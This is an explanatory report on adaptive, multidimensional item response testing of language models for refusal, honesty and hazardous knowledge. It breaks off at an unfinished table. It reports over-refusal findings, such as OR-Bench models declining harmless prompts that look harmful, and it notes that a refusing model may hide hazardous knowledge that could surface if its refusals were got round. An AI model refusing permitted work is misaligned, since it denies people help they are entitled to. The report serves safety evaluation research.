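# Multidimensional adaptive testing of language models for refusal, honesty and hazardous knowledge

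## Item response theory and adaptive testing of model safety

Multidimensional adaptive testing measures several traits of a test-taker at once with a short test, in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Psychologists developed it to test people. Here the test-taker is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The safety-related traits are how readily the model declines requests, how honest its answers are, and how much it knows about subjects, such as pathogens and cyberattacks, that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers and outside evaluators now measure these traits with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of hundreds or thousands of prompts with a rule for scoring each response. Full benchmarks are expensive to run and produce a list of percentages. The practical question is whether one short test could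 instead estimate refusal, honesty and hazardous knowledge separately, with a known margin of error for each.

The statistical methods come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that use a trait of the test-taker and a few properties of the question to calculate the probability of a response. IRT is easiest to understand with a single trait, and most adaptive tests of language models so far have measured only one trait at a time.

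### Why an average pass rate is not enough

Benchmark results are usually summarized by pass rate, the share of items (prompts or questions, each with a scoring rule) on which the model does what the benchmark rewards. This gives every item the same weight. An item that nearly every model passes counts as much as one on which models split evenly, even though an item helps distinguish models only when their results on it differ. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adaptive test called ATLAS and compares plain accuracy with an IRT estimate for more than 3,000 models. Between 23 and 31 percent of the models moved by more than ten places in the ranking, though ten places is a modest change among 3,000. Models with identical accuracy also received different IRT estimates, depending on which items they had passed.

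A worse problem for safety is that benchmarks can reward opposite behavior. A suite might contain 200 harmful requests, where the model earns a point by declining, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, where it earns a point by answering. A model that declines 120 of the harmful requests and answers 80 of the harmless ones scores 67 percent. If its developer then trains it to be more cautious, and it declines 180 and answers 40, its score rises to 73 percent, but the share of harmless requests it refuses triples from 20 to 60 percent. With 100 requests of each kind, the score might not change. A model that declines 60 harmful requests and answers 80 harmless ones scores 70 percent, as does one that declines 90 and answers 50.

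Real models behave roughly like this. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, though newer models refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) conclude from eight safety benchmarks that an unweighted average counts a behavior several times when several benchmarks measure it, and that a model can raise the average by refusing more of everything. Better weights would not resolve this, because any set of weights implies a judgment about how many needless refusals are acceptable for each harmful request declined. Reporting separate estimates leaves that judgment to the reader.

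### What the questions look like

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is an obvious source of items for refusal. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, in categories that range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment. A classifier judges from the model's response whether the model carried out the request. Mazeika's team wanted the classifier to handle awkward cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies. HarmBench was originally used to compare methods of attacking models, but a refusal test can give a model the same requests directly and score a point for each one it does not carry out.

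A test that contains only harmful requests cannot distinguish a discerning model from one that refuses everything, so OR-Bench measures over-refusal. Cui and colleagues use this term to mean refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. To produce many such prompts, they had one language model write toxic requests and then rewrite each as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000.

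*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the source of honesty items most often available. It contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, people often answer, falsely, that you get arthritis. A response passes if it avoids asserting something false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated how informative each answer was.

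These questions measure whether a model gives true answers (truthfulness), not whether it avoids asserting what it represents as false (honesty). A model that has absorbed the arthritis myth from its training data gets the knuckle question wrong without being dishonest, but it receives the same score as a model that represents the myth as false and repeats it anyway. A trait estimated from TruthfulQA is therefore an estimate of truthfulness, and calling it honesty requires other evidence.

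The standard items for hazardous knowledge come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a proxy because they cover the precursors, neighbors and components of the most sensitive facts rather than the facts themselves. The researchers consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to reason its way from separate facts to a weapon.

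WMDP's answer key fixes which of the four options is right, but whoever sets the scoring decides whether choosing it earns a point. Someone measuring a model's knowledge will give the point. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, wanted to measure safety, so they treated a right answer on the biology questions as an unsafe response. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, uses both conventions. The results table in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats lower accuracy as better on WMDP and higher accuracy as better on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark in the same multiple-choice format.

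### The two-parameter logistic model

IRT replaces the pass rate with a model of each single response. Let x = 1 if the response earns the point and x = 0 if it does not, and let θ stand for the trait, the unobserved quantity on which models differ. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, is

P(x = 1 | θ) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of earning the point. The discrimination a determines how steeply that probability rises with θ near b. Because θ has no natural unit, analysts usually set the models' mean to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

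Suppose an invented harmful request has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, where declining earns the point and θ is refusal strictness, the general tendency to decline. A model of average strictness (θ = 0) declines with probability σ(−0.75), about 0.32. The probability is 0.50 at θ = 0.5 and 0.82 at θ = 1.5. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the average model would decline with probability 0.44 and the model at θ = 1.5 with probability 0.62, so a single response would do little to distinguish them. Difficulty here means how strict a model has to be before it declines this request more often than not. The same formula can be written as σ(aθ + d), with d = −ab, here −0.75, which is more convenient when θ is a list of several traits.

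With one trait, reversing the score on WMDP is harmless as long as the label on the scale matches. The reversal replaces P with 1 − P, and 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) equals σ(a((−θ) − (−b))). The trait and the difficulty change sign, so the scale measures lack of knowledge instead of knowledge, but the discrimination stays the same and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. In an average over several benchmarks, however, the same reversal changes the result. For a profile, it is cleaner to count right answers as knowledge and let the reader decide how worrying a high value is.

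The 2PL assumes local independence, meaning that for a given θ, the response to one item carries no information about the response to any other. The probability of a full set of responses is then the product of the separate probabilities. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed responses most probable, usually shifted toward the average by a prior distribution. Responses to two harmful requests will still correlate across models, because stricter models decline more requests, but θ has to account for all of that correlation.

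Local independence can fail when items share a source. For example, five OR-Bench prompts may derive from the same toxic request. A model that is especially likely to refuse requests on that subject will tend to decline all five, whatever its general strictness, so the five responses provide less evidence than five independent ones would. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities anyway will report a smaller margin of error than the data support. An unmodeled second trait has a similar effect, because it correlates the responses to all the items that depend on it.

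Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 2PL with simpler and more complex versions. Within each of their eight benchmarks, discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten, which rules out a model with a single shared value. Adding a guessing parameter, a floor below which the probability of success cannot fall, helped on only one benchmark by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one. But their suite did not include WMDP, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the 2PL lets the probability of success fall toward zero. Li and colleagues included a guessing floor in ATLAS, while Spagliardi and colleagues used the plain 2PL for WMDP's biology questions. The difference could matter for models with very little hazardous knowledge, which are the ones developers most want to certify.

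### How an adaptive test chooses its questions

An adaptive test needs a number for how much an item is likely to reveal about a particular model. The usual choice is Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The derivative of the log-probability of a response with respect to θ is a(x − P), which measures how strongly the response moves the estimate up or down. Because a yes-or-no response has variance P(1 − P), this derivative has mean zero and variance a²P(1 − P). That variance is the item's information. It peaks at a²/4 when θ = b, where both responses are equally likely, and is almost zero when the response is nearly certain.

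Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately 1/√(total information). The earlier request with a = 1.5 provides information of 0.56 for a model at θ = 0.5, but only 0.10 for a model two units higher. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11.1, so it would take 20 such requests for the first model and 110 for the second. Fixed tests are likewise less precise for test-takers far from the difficulty of their items. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes a 50-item test whose difficulties are all near the average. Its standard error is about 0.12 for an average test-taker and more than 0.50 for someone 1.8 standard deviations above average.

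An adaptive test starts with an estimate of the trait, then repeatedly selects an item, observes the response and updates the estimate until it meets a stopping rule. For example, the initial estimate in a test of refusal strictness might be based only on the model coming from a population whose strictness has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first estimate of θ is 0, with a standard error of 1. The algorithm selects a request with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and the model declines. The estimate, which is the most probable value of θ given the prior and the response, rises to 0.49, and the standard error falls to 0.82. The algorithm then compares two requests. One has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so its difficulty almost equals the estimate, and it provides 0.56 units of information. The other is too hard for this model, with b = 1.2, but its higher discrimination, a = 2.0, raises its information to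 0.62. The algorithm selects the second request, and the model complies. The estimate falls to 0.30 and the standard error to 0.70. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about seventeen more items that each provide 0.56 units of information.

Published adaptive tests differ in how they choose items and when they stop. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) always chooses the most informative item and, in its main experiments, stops after a fixed number of items. It also tests stopping once the standard error falls below the typical gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard, which took from about 20 items to more than 80 for one model at different stages of its training. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items, to avoid overusing the same few questions, and stops at a set standard error, with a minimum of 30 items and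 a maximum of 500.

The standard error would make a short profile more useful than a short list of percentages, but it measures only the uncertainty that comes from asking few questions. It assumes that a and b are right for the model under test, that local independence holds, and that the judge, the program that scores each response, makes no systematic mistakes.

### From school tests to language models

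Weiss traces adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. The examiner started a child at a likely level, moved down until the child answered every question at a level correctly, then moved up until the child answered none correctly. In Weiss's worked example, the child sees 60 of 210 questions. The statistical theory owes most to Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service. In *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, Lord (1968) compared rules for choosing each item from the examinee's earlier responses and for scoring the result. David Weiss and G. Gage Kingsbury described the computerized form for educational testing in 1984. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss and Şahin, 2024) reports that many studies since then have found that adaptive tests can be at least 50 percent shorter with no loss of precision.

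Fluid Benchmarking applied both IRT scoring and adaptive item selection to language models. Hofmann and colleagues estimated item parameters from 102 models on six capability benchmarks and then followed six other models through their training. To separate the effects of scoring and selection, they used one benchmark to predict each model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten random items and plain accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with the 2PL cut the error to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 items the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the choice of items matters mostly when the test is short. On MMLU, the method gave better predictions and steadier training curves than random sampling while using one-fiftieth as many items. ATLAS applied adaptive testing to finished models, using a far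 larger calibration pool. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, Li and colleagues needed 41 of 5,600 items to come within 0.157 of the full-benchmark estimate on average.

Researchers began applying adaptive testing to model safety in 2026. Spagliardi and colleagues adapted Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and the biology part of WMDP, and fitted each one separately. They included no benchmark for truthfulness or over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness, but not hazardous knowledge. Items therefore exist for refusal, honesty and hazardous knowledge, and adaptive tests have worked on each, but neither project tested the same pool of models on all three. Spagliardi and colleagues suspect that safety is more than one trait and suggest trying multidimensional item response models next. Hofmann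 and colleagues had already tried such models on their capability benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate one-trait model for each benchmark.

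## How one answer can depend on several traits

A model can lose the point on a WMDP question because it does not know the answer, or because it knows the answer and declines to give it. The 2PL explains both failures with a single trait, so an analyst who fits it to WMDP will count some refusals as ignorance. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) allows several traits to affect one response. The analyst still has to choose how the traits combine, and the choice matters most for a model that has hazardous knowledge and usually withholds it.

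### The multidimensional formula

The most common MIRT model keeps the logistic curve of the 2PL and replaces the single trait with a weighted sum:

P(x = 1 | θ) = σ(a·θ + d).

Here θ is a list of the model's traits, (θR, θH, θK), for refusal strictness, honesty and hazardous knowledge. The list a contains the item's loadings, one weight per trait, and a·θ is short for aRθR + aHθH + aKθK. A trait with a loading of zero has no effect on the response. If the loading is negative, more of the trait makes the scored response less likely. The intercept d sets how easy the item is, since a model at zero on every trait gives the scored response with probability σ(d).

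An item that depends on several traits has no single difficulty, because many combinations of trait levels give a 50 percent chance of earning the point. These combinations satisfy a·θ = −d, which describes a line for two traits and a plane for three.

The formula describes one model's response to one item. To fit it, analysts usually assume that the traits follow a joint normal distribution across models, in which each trait has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the matrix Φ gives the correlation between each pair of traits. Suppose that strictness and hazardous knowledge correlate at 0.5, an invented figure, and that a test has already placed a model's strictness at almost exactly 2. Before the first knowledge question, the best guess for θK is then 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.87, instead of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With the correlation, the test needs fewer questions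 for a model that fits the pattern. But the correlation also pulls the estimate for an exceptional model toward the pattern, so a strict model with little hazardous knowledge would start with too high a knowledge estimate.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues used a prior of this kind in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). They fitted a MIRT model to language models' responses on 27 capability benchmarks. To keep the estimates stable after very few items, they started each new model's estimate from the average and covariance of the traits they had already estimated.

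### One trait per item, or several

Psychometricians distinguish between-item from within-item multidimensionality. In a between-item model, each item loads on only one trait, and the traits are connected only through Φ. For example, *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test* describes a bank of 194 questions about health-related quality of life. Each question measures one of four domains, which include fatigue and physical function, and the domains correlate. In a within-item model, a single item can load on several traits.

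Both structures can make HarmBench and WMDP results correlate across models, but they imply different WMDP scores after a developer retrains a model. Suppose the retraining makes the model refuse more and leaves its knowledge intact. If WMDP questions load only on knowledge, its WMDP score should stay the same. If they also load negatively on strictness, the score will fall, which will look like lost knowledge. Responses from a fixed pool of models are often not enough to determine which structure is right, so the analyst has to set some loadings to zero to give the traits a definite meaning.

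Setting all cross-loadings to zero is common. This is a strong assumption because items are rarely related to a single construct, as *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* points out.

### A general factor beside specific ones

The bifactor model is a within-item model with a fixed pattern of loadings. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, describe its use in language testing, where examiners want one score for general language ability as well as scores for skills such as reading and grammar. Every item loads on a general factor, and each group of items also loads on a specific factor of its own:

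P = σ(agθg + asθs + d),

where g marks the general factor and s the specific factor for that item's group. The factors are uncorrelated. In a safety test, the general factor might turn out to be overall capability, with refusal, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge as the specific factors.

*Calibrating the Test of Relational Reasoning* explains that analysts can estimate a bifactor model only if they force the factors to be uncorrelated, and that each specific factor then covers only what remains after removing the general one. Suppose a WMDP question loads 1.2 on the general factor and 0.8 on the specific factor for hazardous knowledge, with d = 0. A highly capable model at θg = 2 and θs = −1 answers correctly with probability 0.83, compared with 0.69 for an average model at θg = 0 and θs = 1. The capable model knows more about the hazardous subject but gets the lower hazardous-knowledge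 score, because the score measures its knowledge relative to its general ability. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore needs the two factors combined.

A two-tier model avoids this problem by including both several correlated general traits and specific factors. *Psychometric properties of Short Form-36 Health Survey, EuroQol 5-dimensions* treats the specific factors as leftover dependence among subsets of items, and the bifactor model as the special case with one general trait. For a safety profile, θR, θH and θK could be the general traits, and a specific factor could account for the extra correlation among OR-Bench prompts that share a source.

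Krumdick and colleagues modified the bifactor model for their 65 language models. The general factor enters every item with the same weight as the item's difficulty, and the other factors can load on any item instead of belonging to one benchmark. The fitting procedure also favors solutions in which the general factor alone predicts responses well, which makes the estimates more stable when data are scarce. After 16 adaptively chosen items, they could predict a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percent, which was better than a one-trait model. Hofmann and colleagues did not have similar success with multidimensional models, but predicting scores on unfamiliar tasks is a different problem, in which a shared general factor is more useful. Both projects scored answers for correctness, so neither result shows whether refusal would share a general factor with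 knowledge.

### Can knowledge make up for refusal?

Consider a hazardous-knowledge question on which a correct answer earns the point. It has a loading of −0.8 on θR, a loading of 1.6 on θK and d = 0, and honesty plays no part:

P = σ(−0.8θR + 1.6θK).

An average model, at (θR, θK) = (0, 0), answers correctly with probability 0.5. A strict and knowledgeable model at (2, 1) has −1.6 + 1.6 = 0 inside the brackets, so its probability is also 0.5. The answer therefore doesn't help tell the two models apart, and neither would more questions with the same loadings and intercept. A harmful request that loads 1.5 on strictness alone, also with d = 0, does separate them, because the average model declines it with probability 0.50 and the strict one with probability 0.95.

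Psychometricians call the weighted sum compensatory, because a high value on one trait can make up for an unfavorable value on another. If the strict model's knowledge rose from 1 to 3, its chance of a correct answer would rise from 0.5 to 0.96. This is implausible for refusal, because a model that declines nearly all questions about pathogens has no obvious reason to start answering them just because it knows more about them.

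A non-compensatory model multiplies separate probabilities instead of adding up traits. For the same question, it might be

P = σ(2 − 2θR) · σ(2θK).

The first factor is the probability that the model answers, and the second is the probability that an answer is correct. The average model now scores 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44, and the strict, knowledgeable one scores 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.105. More knowledge cannot raise the strict model's score above 0.12. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to capabilities. In its example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is expected to fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low, however far its third exceeds what the task needs.

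The non-compensatory product describes "knows but declines" more naturally, and it separates the first two models in the example. A wrong answer is still ambiguous, though, because a model of average strictness with θK = −1 scores 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105, the same as the strict model with above-average knowledge.

*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) shows how estimates are biased when a problem requires two skills together but the analyst uses the weighted sum instead of the product. Estimates are too low for test-takers who are high on one skill and low on the other, especially for their stronger skill, and slightly too high for those near the average on both. The average error can still be small, and earlier studies cited there found the two forms nearly interchangeable by that measure. In a safety test, the two "skills" would be knowledge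 and willingness to answer, so the weighted sum would underestimate the hazardous knowledge of knowledgeable models that refuse, the models whose knowledge would matter most if someone found a way around the refusals.

The non-compensatory form is harder to fit. With three traits, each item has six parameters instead of four, because every trait needs its own difficulty as well as its own loading. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports that such models did not converge when fitted to a physics test. The software package mirt does offer "partially compensatory" item types for fitting these models.

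*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which form suits language models. The study gave language models from three families 1,040 planning problems, with different amounts of room to reason. It compared how well three statistical models fit the responses using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and for which lower is better. A non-compensatory model with two traits scored 20,978, a one-trait model 21,245 and a compensatory model with two traits 23,033. The compensatory model had little chance of beating the one-trait model, because its formula gives every trait a weight of 1 in every item, so only the sum of the traits, a single number, affects the response. The result supports a product over a single trait, but the study did not test the product against a weighted sum with free loadings.

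### Recording refusals separately

Much of the difficulty comes from giving refusals and wrong answers the same score. An evaluator can instead record whether the model answered and, if it did, whether the answer was right. The evaluator can then model each with an ordinary logistic curve, and no longer has to infer why the model lost a point.

Knowledge is hard to estimate when a model declines nearly every question, because it gives few answers. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a two-pass procedure for factual questions. The model may decline in the first pass, but in the second a new system prompt requires it to answer every question. The same procedure could be tried on hazardous questions, but a model trained to refuse them might keep refusing, and its knowledge would remain unmeasured.

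A refusal can also give some information about a model's knowledge. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) treats people's tendency to respond to test items as a trait distinct from ability. For a set of items, mostly in mathematics, the probability of responding depended significantly on ability, so a blank was evidence of not knowing the answer. The dependence was weak in the logic and verbal sections. Similarly, some apparent safety refusals may come from language models that could not have answered anyway. An analyst can check this by letting the "answered" response load on θK and testing whether the loading differs from zero.

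### When a trait has a desirable range

The weighted sum and the product are both monotonic, meaning that as one trait increases, the probability of earning the point either always rises or always falls. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) makes a version of monotonicity the foundation of the subject and argues that this requirement leaves the weighted sum as the only relevant MIRT model, but accepts that some readers may reject the requirement. It is reasonable for knowledge, since knowing more should not make a knowledge question harder, but questionable for refusal, because a model can be too strict as well as too lenient.

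Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, complain that evaluators routinely use terms such as capability and propensity interchangeably. Roughly, a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a separate response model for propensities, in which each item has an ideal band from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. They start from a product of two logistic curves in the same trait:

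P = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The first curve penalizes having too little of the trait, and the second penalizes having too much. As u goes to infinity, the second curve approaches 1 and leaves the ordinary 2PL, so capabilities are a special case.

The plain product peaks below 1, and the peak is lower when the band is narrow. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not want this. They imagine a system that prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red causes a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong one. The first choice has the narrower band, but a system in the right range should get both right. They therefore replace a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and divide the product by σ(a′r)². The probability is then 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5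 at its limits. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, the two versions give:

| θ | Plain product | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the band) | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2 (outside the band) | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Under the normalized curve, a model exactly in the middle of the band can never fail, so a single failure rules out that value of θ, whatever the model does on the other items. Real models are erratic enough to make this assumption risky.

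To test the method, Romero-Alvarado's team wrote 1,412 easy three-option questions on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about). GPT-4.1 used a rubric to assign each question a band on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then used system prompts to push twelve models to seven levels of each propensity and estimated θ from the answers. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimates correlated with the intended levels at 0.9 or above. The method worked least well for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

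The method worked less well on models without a system prompt. For risk aversion, the measure of fit, on which 1 is perfect, was at least 0.81 for every model under the most risk-averse prompt, but 0.12 or lower for eleven of the twelve models with no system prompt. A likely reason is that an unprompted model falls inside most of the bands and gets most questions right, which leaves little variation to explain. This weakness matters because safety tests are usually meant to measure a model as its developer ships it.

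Romero-Alvarado's team also tested whether propensities improve predictions of which questions a model will get right. They used 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, and trained a classifier on the capabilities that each question demands. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with neutral prompts. On six benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on an unseen benchmark, and close to zero otherwise. Replacing each band with its midpoint made predictions on the reading questions worse, as expected, because an item that only a neutral model can pass may have the same midpoint as one that any model can pass. These gains are small, and they are evidence only for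 the bands, because the classifier did not use the response curve.

None of the four propensities was refusal, and refusal may not need a hill-shaped curve. Suppose a model declines a particular harmful request with probability σ(θR + 1) and answers a particular harmless one with probability σ(1 − θR), earning a point for each. Both curves are monotonic, but the probability of earning both points is their product, which is the plain product in the table and peaks at θR = 0. A middle range of θR is desirable because good results are wanted on both kinds of request, and ordinary loadings of opposite sign can represent this.

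Scoring the two requests separately is also more informative. At θR = 0, the two scores together provide 0.39 units of Fisher information about strictness, while a single pass-or-fail score for the pair provides none, because a failure is equally likely to mean that the model was too strict or too lenient.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) moved in this direction, perhaps without intending to, in their follow-up project, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They released 8,376 questions on 28 propensities, again leaving out refusal. Every question has an intended band that runs from one end of the scale to a cutoff, so a model can fail in only one direction. When a second language model assigned bands to the finished questions, it matched both intended limits exactly on 30.5 percent of them and came within one level on both for 83.2 percent. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the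 questions to estimate any model's propensities.

A true hill-shaped item would be a borderline request whose best response is a partial answer, so that a flat refusal and full compliance both lose the point. Even then, a judge could record whether the model refused, answered partially or complied fully, and the analyst would know whether it had failed by refusing or by complying too much.

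## How sparse loadings give each trait a fixed meaning

In the MIRT formula, many combinations of traits and loadings give the same probability for every response. An analyst who lets software estimate all the loadings freely therefore has no basis for calling one trait refusal strictness and another hazardous knowledge. To give each trait a fixed meaning, the analyst has to add assumptions, usually that the loadings are sparse, meaning most are zero.

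### Why the axes are arbitrary

Suppose refusal strictness and hazardous knowledge are independent and normally distributed across models. A harmful request loads 1.5 on θR alone, and a knowledge question loads 1.6 on θK alone. Now define two new traits:

u = (θK + θR)/√2 and v = (θK − θR)/√2.

Like the original traits, u and v are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The request loads 1.06 on u and −1.06 on v, and the knowledge question loads 1.13 on both. A model at (θR, θK) = (2, 1) has u = 2.12 and v = −0.71. Its weighted sum for the request is 1.5 × 2 = 3 with the old traits and 1.06 × 2.12 + 1.06 × 0.71 = 3 with the new ones. Its weighted sum for the knowledge question is 1.6 with either pair. The sums are equal for every model and every item, so both pairs of traits fit any data equally well.

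The new traits would be easy to name. A model with high v knows a lot about hazardous subjects and seldom refuses, so someone might call v practical risk. A model with high u is knowledgeable and cautious. Software that estimates the loadings freely may return θR and θK, or u and v, or axes at any angle in between.

Psychometricians call this rotational indeterminacy. For any invertible matrix T, replacing θ with Tθ and a with (T⁻¹)ᵀa leaves a·θ unchanged. With three traits, T has nine entries that the analyst must fix. Setting each trait's standard deviation to 1 fixes three and leaves six. If the analyst also assumes that the traits are uncorrelated, only rotations and reflections remain, and a rotation in three dimensions has three angles. Even after the angles are fixed, a·θ stays the same if the analyst reverses the signs of a trait and its loadings or reorders the traits along with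 their loadings, so 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent solutions remain.

Rotated or reflected versions of the traits and loadings all make the same predictions, so the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting scores. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026), which uses a MIRT model to predict responses to new questions, therefore constrains its traits and loadings only enough to make them unique up to a rotation or reflection. A profile needs stronger constraints because each trait must have a fixed meaning. In *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2017) warn that when a trait cannot be identified from the data, its interpretation may not be valid.

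### Fixing the axes before or after fitting

Echelon constraints are the simplest remedy. With three uncorrelated traits, the analyst lets one item load only on the first trait and another only on the first two, and leaves all other items free. The three zero loadings fix the three rotation angles, and requiring one positive loading per trait fixes the signs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used echelon constraints when they fitted MIRT models directly to the responses of 134 language models on 5,055 safety items.

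Uniqueness is easy to get this way. Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2023), in *Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, prove a sufficient condition for a similar formula that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The condition is that after any one item is removed, the rest still contain two separate groups that can each distinguish all the traits. For three traits this takes at least seven items, and safety benchmarks have hundreds. But a unique solution can still be meaningless, because the first trait is whatever the first item measures. If that item is a knowledge question that some models decline, the first trait will be a blend of knowledge and leniency. Putting a different item first would give different traits but the same predictions.

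The analyst can also fit the loadings freely and then rotate them until they are easy to interpret. This requires choosing a criterion that favors a few large loadings and many small ones, such as minimizing the sum of the absolute loadings. In the example above, that sum is 3.1 for θR and θK and 4.4 for u and v, so the criterion recovers the original traits. Rotation methods differ in whether they let the traits correlate.

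Rotation rarely produces exact zeros. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) points out that sampling error keeps the estimates away from zero even when the true loadings are zero, and that the rotated table is often too dense. Analysts therefore delete loadings whose absolute value is below a cutoff, which Cho, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Variational Estimation for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, describe as arbitrary. With a cutoff of 0.3, they would delete an estimate of −0.28 but keep one of −0.32. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, offer a more principled approach, with confidence intervals for the rotated loadings and criteria that favor sparse tables more strongly.

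### A fixed table of items and traits

Instead of looking for zeros afterwards, the analyst can decide in advance which items measure which traits. Psychometricians record these decisions in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each trait. A 1 lets the software estimate that loading, and a 0 fixes it at zero. A cautious analyst might write this table for a safety test:

| Item | θR | θH | θK |
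|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about a common misconception | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hazardous-knowledge question | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table allows for a model declining any kind of question, which seems prudent, but it gives a fixed meaning only to θR. If we replace θK with θK + ½θR and reduce each knowledge question's loading on θR by half its loading on θK, every probability stays the same and every zero in the table is still a zero. "Hazardous knowledge" could therefore contain any amount of refusal strictness, and so could honesty.

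Chen and colleagues call a trait structurally identifiable if any two solutions that give the same distribution of responses agree on how the trait varies across the population, apart from its scale and sign. Adding items that measure θK alone would achieve this for hazardous knowledge, but such items aren't necessary. If some items measure refusal and knowledge and others measure knowledge and honesty, knowledge is the only trait the two groups share, which is enough to identify it. Cho and colleagues use the simplest rule, which is that each trait has one item that measures only that trait. With three traits, this sets six loadings to zero, matching the six values that remain undetermined when the traits can correlate.

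Assuming that the traits are uncorrelated would also fix their meaning in the cautious table, because it would rule out replacing θK with θK + ½θR, which correlates with θR. But the fit would then turn any real correlation between knowledge and strictness into cross-loadings.

### Does a fixed table make profiles reproducible?

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SKILLEVAL* on the responses of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions from five capability benchmarks. To build the Q-matrix, they asked GPT-4o-mini which skills each question requires, then grouped the 13,276 resulting phrases by meaning into 100 skill clusters. Each question measures 1.5 of these on average. A small neural network predicts whether a model will answer correctly from its mastery of the relevant skills, the question's difficulty on each skill and a single discrimination parameter.

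They trained SkillEval five times with different random seeds and compared it with IRTNet, a neural response model without a Q-matrix, in which every question can draw on every dimension. For each dimension, they correlated the language models' values in one training run with their values in another. They then repeated the comparison after rotating one run to match the other as closely as possible:

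| Response model | As learned | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
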